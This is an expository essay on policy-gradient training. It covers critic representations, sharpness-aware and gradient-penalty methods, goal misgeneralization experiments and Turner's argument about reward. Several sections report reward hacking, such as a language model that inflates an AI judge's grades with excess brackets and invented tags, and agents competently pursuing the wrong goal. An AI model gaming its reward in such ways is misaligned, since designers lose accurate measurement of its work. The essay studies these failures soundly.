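*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO agents whose policy and critic share a network with agents that have a separate network for each. With separate networks, the policy's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features had, and the critic's carried 35% more. This supports the idea that the critic encourages memorization. However, the policy's features also carried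 37% more information about value than the shared features had, so predicting value and memorizing levels are evidently different things.

Even with a separate network, the critic does more than lower the variance of the policy's updates. Garcin and colleagues report that it also biases those updates and affects which data the agent collects. PPO also uses the critic's predictions in place of some future rewards, so errors in those predictions can bias the average update.

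Even a more accurate baseline with no such bias would change which actions the updates reinforce. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) proposes telling only the critic which of several training environments the agent is in, without changing the policy's inputs or how it samples actions. If two environments look identical but have average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, a critic that can't distinguish them predicts 0.5 for both. A reward of 0.6 in the easier environment then reinforces the actions that led to it. A critic that knows the environment predicts 0.8, so the same reward discourages those actions. Replacing a bad baseline with a good one therefore changes more than the amount of noise, even when the critic and the policy share no weights.

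## Flat policies, robustness and reward hacking

Even if baseline noise did lead training to flatter policies, this would matter only if flat policies behaved differently from sharp ones. Several groups have tested whether they do by training simulated robots and language models with algorithms modified to favor flat policies. The flatter policies coped better with disturbances and were less prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that don't serve the designers' goals. None of these experiments varied the baseline, so they provide no evidence on whether baseline noise leads to flatter policies.

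### From parameters to actions

In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) trained agents to reach a goal beyond two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. Agents trained with ordinary PPO took the shortest path, so close to the obstacles that a slight error could cause a collision. Agents trained to find flat policies stayed farther from the obstacles.

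The flat policies came from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each SAM update computes the usual gradient, moves the parameters a fixed distance in the direction that lowers reward fastest, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original parameters and applies the second gradient. Training therefore improves roughly the worst policy in the neighbourhood instead of the current one.

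Lee and Yoon also give an argument for why flatness should make a policy robust. Suppose the expected reward stays the same under every parameter change of length up to $E$. A change $\epsilon$ shifts the policy's average action in a given state by about $J\epsilon$, where the Jacobian $J$ contains the sensitivity of the average action to each parameter. Since the reward didn't change, the agent must also tolerate that shift in its actions. They conclude that the policy tolerates action disturbances up to a size $\Delta$, with

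$$\Delta \le \lVert J\rVert E + O(E^2).$$

Flatness alone doesn't determine robustness, because rescaling a network changes its flatness. Accounting for the Jacobian partly addresses this objection. If a steering angle is $10\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the flat region is a tenth as wide but the Jacobian is ten times as large, so their product stays the same.

However, the formula gives an upper limit, and a guarantee needs a lower one. Suppose a parameter change of length 0.1 can move one joint of a robot by 1 unit but another by only 0.01. Flatness within that distance then covers disturbances in every direction only up to 0.01. A parameter change also shifts the actions in all states together. If an agent steers by $\theta$ times its position, changing $\theta$ pushes it left on one side of the track and right on the other. A steady wind pushes it the same way on both sides, so flatness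 in $\theta$ doesn't guarantee robustness to wind.

### Tests on simulated robots

Lee and Yoon compared PPO with and without SAM on three simulated walking robots, with five training runs per method. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the trained agents' actions.

| Robot | Return kept under noise, PPO | Return kept, PPO with SAM | Largest curvature, PPO | Largest curvature, PPO with SAM |
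|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 31% | 76% | 15,193 | 276 |
| Hopper | 46% | 61% | 131 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 12% | 40% | 7,240 | 272 |

For each robot, the flatter policy was also the more robust one. Across robots, however, curvature is a poor guide to robustness. PPO's Hopper policy had less curvature than SAM's Walker2d policy but kept a similar share of its return. Without noise, SAM also raised the return on HalfCheetah from 4,758 to 6,523, so it improved performance as well as robustness.

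Changes to the robot's body gave a similar result. When the Walker2d's torso was 20% heavier, PPO's return fell from 4,957 to 782, while the return of PPO with SAM rose from 5,205 to 5,284. The formal argument covers only disturbed actions, and Lee and Yoon give only an informal reason why it should extend to altered physics. Flatness isn't the only way to get this robustness. RARL is an older method that trains the agent against an adversary that disturbs it, and its return fell only from 4,393 to 4,343 in the same test.

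One of their experiments comes close to testing a bad baseline. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards during training, then measured returns in the normal environment. As with the shifted pendulum rewards, this noise acts like a randomly varying baseline, so it adds gradient noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

With noisy rewards, PPO's returns fell by 23% on HalfCheetah, 7% on Hopper and 54% on Walker2d. When PPO was combined with SAM, they fell by 8%, 4% and 17%. PPO's critic also learned from the noisy rewards, so gradient noise may not explain the whole loss. Lee and Yoon don't report how flat the policies trained with noisy rewards were. If the noise did make PPO's policies flatter, the added flatness didn't make up for the lost reward.

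### Flatness and caution

Flatness-seeking updates can also make an agent more cautious while it learns. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, apply SAM to the policy but limit the temporary step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities, using the Fisher information. They calculated the effect on a policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. With a temporary step of length 0.1, an action three standard deviations from the mean counts about 30% more than usual if its advantage is negative, and 24% less if it is positive. An action one standard deviation away counts about 1% less in both cases. The policy therefore learns more from rare mistakes than from rare successes. (The calculation gives each action its own temporary step, whereas the algorithm takes one step for the whole batch.)

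They added the method to several algorithms for training agents under safety limits and ran five seeds on each of four tasks. Two tasks required a robot to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and two required a simulated animal or walker to run without falling. The method improved safety, return or both in every task. It also reduced the most unsafe episodes, which an average can hide. Limiting the temporary step by the Fisher information worked better than limiting its length in parameter space.

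Baseline noise would tend to move the policy in different directions from SHAPO's temporary step. Suppose the Fisher information is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the gradient is equally large along both. SHAPO's temporary step is then a hundred times as long in the second direction as in the first. But the noise that a badly chosen baseline adds through the term proportional to the Fisher information has a standard deviation ten times as large in the first direction as in the second. The success of the Fisher version is therefore poor evidence that baseline noise would make an agent cautious.

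Mani and colleagues also applied SAM to the critic alone, which changes how the baseline is learned. Return improved, but safety did not improve in the two tasks with hazards. Most of the safety benefit came from applying SAM to the policy.

### Why a flat policy might resist reward hacking

Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train on a substitute called a proxy reward. For a language model, this might be a score from another model trained on human preferences. Reward hacking happens when a policy learns to produce responses that the proxy scores too highly. The usual remedy is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which limits how far the policy's probabilities can move from those of a reference model, normally the policy at the start of training. This keeps the policy near responses on which the proxy is reasonably accurate, but it also limits what the policy can learn.

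In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose penalizing the length of the policy gradient instead. Training then maximizes

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They argue in three steps that this favours policies for which the proxy is accurate.

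If the gradient of $J$ is small throughout a region, $J$ is nearly flat there, because over a small distance it changes by at most that distance times the largest gradient along the way. But the penalty on gradient size is zero at the exact top of any peak, just as the supervised penalty is zero at a perfect fit. It can therefore favour a broad peak only through its effect on the surrounding slopes.

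The next step connects flatness in parameters to flatness in actions, extending the argument from Lee and Yoon. It assumes that the policy adds Gaussian noise $Z$ of fixed size to an average action, and that parameter changes can shift this average in every direction. The proxy must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance between actions. If flatness ensures that shifting the average action by up to $D$ costs at most $\hat L$ in expected proxy reward, then the slope of the proxy at the average action is at most

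$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert.$$

A steeper slope would make some shift cause a loss of more than $\hat L$. The last term is needed because the policy's random actions blur the surface in the flatness condition.

This limits how often the policy samples two similar actions with very different proxy rewards. For example, suppose the actions are numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\beta = 1$ and $D = 0.2$. We call a pair of nearby actions sharp if their proxy rewards differ by more than half the largest distance that counts as nearby. At most 1.4% of pairs are sharp if $\hat L = 0.01$, and at most 18% if $\hat L = 0.03$.

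The final step shows that sharp pairs are errors. It assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. Two actions within a distance $\delta$ then differ by at most $L\delta$ in true reward. If their proxy rewards differ by more than a larger number $K$, the proxy must be wrong about them. Measuring the proxy's accuracy by how well it predicts which of two responses a person prefers, Ackermann and colleagues prove that

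$$\text{excess prediction loss} \ge 2\left(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P(\text{sharp pair}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and sharp pairs 10% of the time, the excess loss is at least 0.013. A coin flip has a total loss of 0.69.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the proxy's error. Removing sharp pairs removes one source of error, but the proxy can still be badly wrong where it is perfectly smooth. The assumptions also fit language models poorly, since text doesn't vary continuously and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest comparing responses by meaning, but they acknowledge that the true reward for a maths answer may be far from smooth, because one wrong digit can make the answer worthless.

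Evidence from image generation bears more directly on whether sharp proxies are inaccurate. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained an image generator to maximize one model of human preferences and scored the images with two others. They measured sharpness by how far the reward fell after a tiny, worst-case change to the image. Sharpness correlated with the two other scores at −0.80 and −0.67. This fits the argument, but the measurements were taken over the course of training, and anything that grew steadily as the images got worse would show a similar correlation. Their method also differentiates the reward model directly, so it needs no policy-gradient baseline.

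### Results in language models

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with several kinds of proxy. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to solve GSM8K maths problems, and another small model graded its answers from 1 to 5. The judge was given the correct answer, but the trained model still learned to inflate its grades with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The team measured true accuracy separately.

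They also trained models using a program to check the answers, and trained models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final responses against reference answers. The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and win rate for AlpacaFarm.

| Task and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
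|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with a model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with a program as judge, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a program as judge, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

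The gradient penalty did best in every row. Its advantage over no regularization on GSM8K was much larger with the judge that the model could fool, as expected if the penalty reduces reward hacking. The unregularized 1.5B model ended at 1.9%, down from 37.5% before training. The 0.5B GSM8K results are averages of three runs, and the 1.5B results come from single runs.

The comparison on AlpacaFarm was fair to the KL penalty, because the team tuned its strength separately for each model. On GSM8K they tuned neither penalty's strength. They also repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times with the 1.5B model, training a new reward model each time. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

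Reward hacking can also mean that a model concentrates on the easy part of its reward. On GSM8K with a program as judge, the 0.5B model without regularization earned more reward for correct formatting than the model with the gradient penalty, but solved fewer problems. On the harder MATH problems, a 1.5B model without regularization fell from 15.2% to 14.3% accuracy on the hardest group between steps 250 and 1,000, while improving a little on the easiest. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. This is arguably not reward hacking, since the reward measured mostly what the designers wanted, but the penalty did spread the improvement more evenly.

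### Resetting the reference model

Training may also favour flat policies without an explicit penalty. Some teams use a KL penalty but periodically replace its reference model with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that these resets work as implicit regularization, because training continues long enough between them for the gradient to become small.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one, trained to imitate it, as the proxy. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random parameter changes, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. Resets raised the share of comparisons won from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the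 0.5B Qwen model. For the 1.5B Qwen model, it barely changed, going from 82.5% to 82.0%.

A simpler explanation is that each reset loosens the constraint. If training reaches the optimum between resets, $k$ successive rounds with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round with strength $\beta/k$. The team therefore compared five rounds at 0.3 with one at 0.06. The two gave similar proxy reward, but the five rounds with resets earned much more true reward. Gradually reducing the penalty without resets also helped, but less.

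So the path of training matters, as the flatness explanation requires. But Ackermann and colleagues also suggest that each new reference keeps the policy close to a good region found in the previous round, which could help without any preference for flatness. Even if implicit regularization is responsible, it needn't come from gradient noise. The earlier expansion showed that finite steps penalize the length of the gradient under any baseline, even without noise.

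### Adding flatness while reducing noise

Ackermann and colleagues used the group-mean baseline in all their policy-gradient runs, with or without the gradient penalty. A designer can therefore reduce noise with a baseline and seek flatness by other means. If flatness is what helps, the designer does not need to keep a poor baseline for its noise.

In practice, noise and the penalty are harder to separate. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes a sampled gradient $\hat g$, moves the parameters by $-\varepsilon\hat g$, and computes a second gradient $\hat g'$. The update then follows

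$$\hat g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(\hat g' - \hat g).$$

In the maths experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the update was $\hat g'$. This is the SAM update, except that the length of the temporary step depends on the length of the gradient.

Both gradients use the same responses, which saves time and cancels much of the noise in their difference. The alternative is to generate new responses after the temporary step. If the two gradients then have independent noise of equal variance, the update's variance is $(\gamma/\varepsilon)^2 + (1-\gamma/\varepsilon)^2$ times that of an ordinary gradient. The team compared both versions on the summarization task, with one run per setting.

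| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Relative noise variance, new responses | Score, same responses | Score, new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.58 | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 58.4% | 49.3% |
| 0.003 | 13 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.01 | 181 | 47.6% | 39.3% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the worse results with new responses to higher variance. This is plausible for the two strongest penalties. But at a penalty of 0.001, the noise is no greater than in ordinary training, and the gap is the largest in the table. That gap must be due to either chance or a difference in the average update.

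The average update does differ. When the responses stay fixed, the second gradient doesn't reflect the fact that the changed policy would produce different responses. Importance weights would correct for this, but the main experiments left them out. As a result, the change in the average gradient depends on

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\nabla^2\log\pi\right]$$

instead of the true curvature, $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)(uu^\top+\nabla^2\log\pi)]$, where $u$ is the score. The baseline cancels in the second expression but not in the first.

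For the two-action policy with rewards of 1 and 0, the second derivative of the log-probability is $-p(1-p)$ for both actions. At $p = 0.9$, the true curvature is −0.072. Without the correction, the estimate averages −0.081 with no baseline and exactly zero with the value baseline. In a language model, the average with the value baseline needn't be zero, but the estimate still depends on the baseline. An experiment that compares baselines under this penalty would therefore change both the average update and the noise.

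This also makes the cause of the gains less certain. The modified update reduced reward hacking but isn't exactly the gradient penalty in the theory. Because it uses the same responses twice, it also penalizes the length of the *sampled* gradient, and some of that length is noise. The learning rate was also higher for the gradient penalty, at 0.000005 instead of 0.000003, although the team had tried both values for the unregularized maths runs.

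### Preserving rare solutions

Flatness may also affect how many different solutions a language model can find. Reinforcement learning usually improves a model's first attempt at a problem, but it can make rare correct solutions even rarer. With hundreds of attempts per problem, the original model sometimes solves more problems than the trained one.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, preprint, October 2026) added SAM to GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, which all use group-mean baselines. CISPO clips importance weights without discarding any tokens. The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 maths problems, with six responses per prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five test sets and three training runs.

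| Algorithm | One attempt, standard | One attempt, with SAM | 256 attempts, standard | 256 attempts, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| DAPO | 16.3 | 16.3 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| CISPO | 15.7 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

Each result comes from only three runs, so the confidence intervals for 256 attempts are wide and overlap in every row. But SAM also improved the 256-attempt score of a smaller Llama model with all three algorithms, by 1.2 to 2.0 points, so the direction of the effect is consistent. After GRPO training, the Qwen model could no longer solve 6.3% of the test problems that the original model could solve, and it gained 5.4%. With SAM, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%.

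On a set of short programming problems, adding SAM to GRPO raised the score with 256 attempts from 85.6% to 89.6% but lowered the first-attempt score from 56.7% to 54.5%. In maths, both the gain and the loss were larger when SAM was used on every fifth update instead of every tenth.

Kim and colleagues confirmed that the policy was flatter with SAM. Small random changes to the parameters raised the training loss by an average of 0.06 with SAM and 0.44 without it. They also found that SAM slowed the growth of the gap in probability between common and rare correct responses. Their theorem adds little to these measurements because it assumes that the effect of flatness on this gap outweighs the remaining terms, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

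Their method also adjusts the length of the temporary step to the difficulty of the prompts and subtracts the mean from the gradient in SAM updates. They subtract the mean partly because SAM works poorly with noisy gradients, especially early in training. If so, a better baseline should *help* SAM find flat policies.

Baseline noise could even eliminate alternative correct solutions, which SAM helped to preserve. In the bandit with two equally good arms, for example, the noise could make the policy favour one arm by chance.

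Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, try to shorten the gradient in another way, by giving less weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63. They justify the method with a bound on performance on new problems, but for a model of that size and 10,000 training examples, the bound's error term is more than a thousand times the largest possible loss, so the bound can't explain the gain. Reweighting tokens also changes what the model learns from each response, so the improvement may have little to do with flatness.

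### Flat but wrong

A policy can be flat and still exploit its proxy. Suppose a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, regardless of content. A policy that pads every answer would keep most of its reward after a small change to its parameters, because its answers would still be long. The proxy is smooth here, so penalizing sharpness would not discourage padding. The softmax policy that nearly always chooses a bad arm is a simpler example.

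In a LessWrong discussion, *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies*, one participant doubts that reward hacking is generally more "brittle" than honest behaviour. The difference between the two depends on what people wanted, and neither the model nor the reward function has to represent that, so there is no reason to expect sensitivity to parameter changes to identify hacking in general. The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues don't contradict this, because strange brackets and invented tags are the kind of narrow exploit that a sharpness penalty should catch.

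Ackermann and colleagues give a similar warning. They didn't see their method settle on a flat, incorrect optimum, but they write that if a proxy has one, the penalty could even cause reward hacking. Monitoring the gradient for signs of trouble could then mislead the designers, because the gradient would stay small while the policy exploited the proxy.

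## Which internal strategies and goals survive training

Gradient noise could matter most when two strategies earn exactly the same reward. The expected gradient then doesn't favour the intended strategy, so which one the agent learns can depend on the initial weights, the network's structure and the noise. The maze agent that heads for the green door instead of the exit is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

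### Two cues that always agree

Suppose an agent should go left when there is cheese on the left. In training the cheese is always in the left-hand corner, so a cheese cue and a corner cue always appear together. Let the probability of going left be the logistic function of $z = w_1 + w_2$, where $w_1$ is the weight on the cheese cue and $w_2$ the weight on the corner cue. Every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its initial value whatever the baseline. Which cue the agent relies on more therefore depends only on initialization.

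The result changes if the network handles one cue differently. Suppose the cheese cue passes through two layers with the same positive weight, so that $z = w_1^2 + w_2$. An update that adds $\delta$ to $w_2$ now multiplies $w_1$ by $1+2\delta$. If noise adds 0.1 to $w_2$ and then subtracts it, $w_2$ returns to its starting value, but $w_1$ ends up 4% smaller. Noise therefore shrinks $w_1$, as label noise shrank the unneeded parameters in HaoChen and colleagues' model. The expected gradient can restore $z$, but the agent will rely more on the corner than before.

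Each small update lowers $\tfrac12\log w_1 - w_2$ by about $\delta^2$, whether $\delta$ is positive or negative, so noise that changes the agent's behaviour slightly and then changes it back still contributes to the shift from cheese to corner. The average of $\delta^2$ includes the variance of the gradient, so a baseline that adds noise speeds up this shift.

If the corner cue passed through two layers and the cheese cue through one, the same noise would favour the cheese cue. In this example, noise favours the cue that the network can use more directly, whether or not it is the intended one. Nobody knows which cues a large network can use more directly.

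### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes. In the tests, the agents had to choose between two new objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line. The study found that when different goals fit the training equally well, chance can determine which one an agent learns.

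Most of the first 100 agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. Their apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended on the line's colour. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line equally well through either channel. When the team removed the background textures and retrained, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

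Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

Only the random seed differed between training runs, so equally competent agents can end up pursuing different goals. But the seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from gradient noise. The agents were trained with PPO, which uses a learned baseline, so an ordinary baseline evidently doesn't remove this kind of variation.

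### How often the goals must come apart

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the right one earns slightly more reward in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often two goals have to earn different rewards in training before an agent learns the right one. In their Cheese in the Corner environment, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a randomly generated maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the team varied the share of training mazes in which it could be anywhere. They trained eight agents per setting for 200 million steps, again using PPO with a learned baseline.

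The agents went to the corner and ignored the cheese in many test mazes until that share reached about 10%. In a second environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, even though the dish took up six input channels and the cheese only one. The failing agents competently reached the cheese when it was in its usual place, and the corner or the dish when it wasn't.

Even when only 1% of mazes were counterexamples, with the cheese placed randomly, an agent met at least 15,000 of them. A policy that ignored the cheese in all of these mazes would lose at most 0.01 in average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of such situations is no larger than the shortfall in reward one will accept, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find that policy.

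The remedy was to train more often on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. For an agent that ignores the cheese, those are mazes with the cheese outside the corner. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method learned the intended goal once such mazes made up 1% of the original mix. The most reliable way to control which of two goals an agent learns is therefore to train it more often where the goals earn different rewards. The experiments didn't vary the baseline, so they don't show whether gradient noise affects the 10% threshold.

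### Complexity measured by volume

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of why agents might learn a simple, wrong strategy before a complex, right one. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best possible expected return and the policy's, and complexity by the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$.

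The exponent $\lambda$ is defined using the set of parameters near a solution that have regret at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the solution's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby parameters do nearly as well as the solution.

| Extra regret near the solution | Volume proportional to | $\lambda$ |
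|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ having no effect | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |

The first two rows show how $\lambda$ differs from flatness. Making a valley a hundred times more curved makes it ten times narrower but doesn't change the exponent. In the simplest cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions that affect the loss, however strongly they affect it. The rescaling of weights that Dinh and colleagues used to make flat solutions sharp doesn't change $\lambda$ either.

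The theory describes an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameters instead of taking gradient steps. After $n$ episodes, this distribution is

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ is the initial distribution and $G_n(w)$ is the regret of parameters $w$ as estimated from the episodes $D_n$. Because other policies may have generated those episodes, the estimate reweights each one by its relative probability under $w$.

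The total probability near a solution $w_0$ depends on how good the solution is and how much volume surrounds it. The factor $e^{-nG_n}$ is appreciable only where the extra regret is below about $1/n$, and the volume of that region is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm of the total, before normalization, gives the free energy:

$$F_n = nG_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + \text{smaller terms}.$$

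The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Regret counts in proportion to $n$, but complexity only in proportion to $\log n$, so a simple solution with higher regret can win at first and lose later. If solution 1 is simpler and solution 2 has lower regret, the switch comes at a critical sample size $n^*$ given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{G_1-G_2}.$$

Suppose one solution's complexity is higher by 100 and its regret is lower by 0.1. The learner switches to it from the simpler solution after about 9,100 episodes, or about 117,000 if the regrets differ by only 0.01. If the regrets are equal, the learner never switches, and its preference for the simpler solution keeps growing. In this theory, an agent that always finds its cheese in the corner has no reason to learn to seek the cheese itself if going to the corner is simpler.

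The proof assumes that no episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position, which holds when actions have predictable effects. Solutions that are only locally optimal must also meet a condition on the variance of the regret estimate, which has to be checked case by case. The proof also assumes that the network can represent an optimal policy exactly, but a softmax network can only approach a policy that never makes a wrong move.

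### From a fixed route to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a simplified Cheese in the Corner, an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In the main set of 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The agents passed through up to three main phases, and the team estimated $\lambda$ at several points in each.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average estimate of $\lambda$ | Standard deviation |
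|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each phase change, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose sharply, as the theory predicts. An agent in the second phase collects the cheese in about 58% of training episodes. It succeeds in every episode with cheese in the corner, and in the 29% of other episodes where the cheese happens to lie above the agent, to its left, or both. If the designers had stopped training there, they would have had a capable agent with the wrong goal.

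The timing of the phases fits the theory less well. Agents stayed in the first phase longer when the discount factor was closer to 1. The theory can explain this, because wasted steps then reduce the return less, but smaller differences in return also produce smaller gradients, which would slow any policy-gradient method. Elliott and colleagues also expected that placing the cheese at random more often would strengthen the incentive to leave the first phase. But according to the formula they fitted to the data, agents reach the second phase later in that case.

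The third phase is the most interesting for the question about noise, because in every run the estimate of $\lambda$ gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that training was moving towards simpler internal representations of the same behaviour.

The estimate of $\lambda$ could also have fallen because the policy grew more confident. To estimate $\lambda$, the team took many small noisy steps from the trained parameters, with a weak pull to keep them nearby, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. A softmax policy that is more certain of its moves loses less reward when its parameters shift, so the estimate can fall without any change in how the network finds the cheese. The length of the weight vector grew throughout training, which fits this explanation.

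The estimates also cover quite a large neighbourhood around the trained policy. An estimate of 329 means that regret rose by an average of 0.33 during the noisy steps, and the best possible average return in this setting is about 0.86. Many of the sampled policies must therefore have been much worse than the trained one, but the definition of $\lambda$ concerns policies that are almost as good.

The team also estimated $\lambda$ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. In these episodes, an agent that heads for the corner and one that heads for the cheese both have zero regret, so their rewards are identical. The estimate still often jumped or changed slope when agents switched from one strategy to the other. These estimates varied much more, both within and between runs, but they suggest that the geometry around a policy can sometimes reveal a change of strategy that doesn't affect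 its reward on the same episodes.

### What the gridworld says about baselines

Elliott and colleagues trained their agents using REINFORCE with no baseline and didn't compare baselines. The free-energy formula doesn't include gradient noise. It favors simple solutions because of their volume, and linking this to actual training requires an argument that gradient steps reach regions in proportion to their volume, which Elliott and colleagues call an open problem. The link would be fairly direct if training added steady noise of equal strength in every direction, as the method for estimating $\lambda$ roughly does after rescaling each parameter, but policy-gradient noise varies with both direction and policy.

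A baseline would have greatly changed the noise in this grid. In five sixths of positions, the mouse and the cheese share neither a row nor a column, so two moves are equally good. Without a baseline, whichever move the agent takes becomes more likely, as in the bandit with two equally good arms. With an exact value baseline, an agent that already takes only shortest routes would get no update from either move.

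The theory scores an episode by its regret, which amounts to using the best possible return from the starting position as a baseline, while the experiment used the raw return. Both give the same expected gradient, but an optimal agent in this grid has zero regret in every episode, so its regret-based gradient has no noise. The gradual fall in $\lambda$ therefore happened with noise that a good baseline would have removed, and no one has checked whether it also happens without that noise.

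### Reward as a cause of learning

An agent can earn the highest possible reward without having reward as its goal. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that in policy-gradient training, reward shapes a policy's computations and need not be something the policy pursues. If people reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the updates strengthen whatever makes it recognize trash, pick it up and drop it in the can, and the robot doesn't have to represent reward for this to happen.

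Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Turner also rejects arguments based on theorems that learning converges to a reward-maximizing policy, because these theorems require the agent to explore far more than a real one would. Rewards that an agent never encounters can't reinforce its behavior, just as a person who never tries a drug doesn't become addicted to it.

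The REINFORCE update fits this account because the reward enters it only through a number that multiplies the score. A baseline changes that number. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without a baseline, successes have a weight of 1 and failures 0, so the agent learns only by repeating what worked. With a value baseline of 0.99, successes have a weight of 0.01 and failures −0.99, so it learns mostly by avoiding what failed. The average update is the same in both cases. If these two ways of learning produce different computations, the difference must come from gradient noise or its interaction with later updates.

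Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The weaker statement leaves more room for chance, because a network can usually make an action more likely in many ways. Turner also acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model has effects the essay doesn't analyse. Not everyone accepts the essay's main claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

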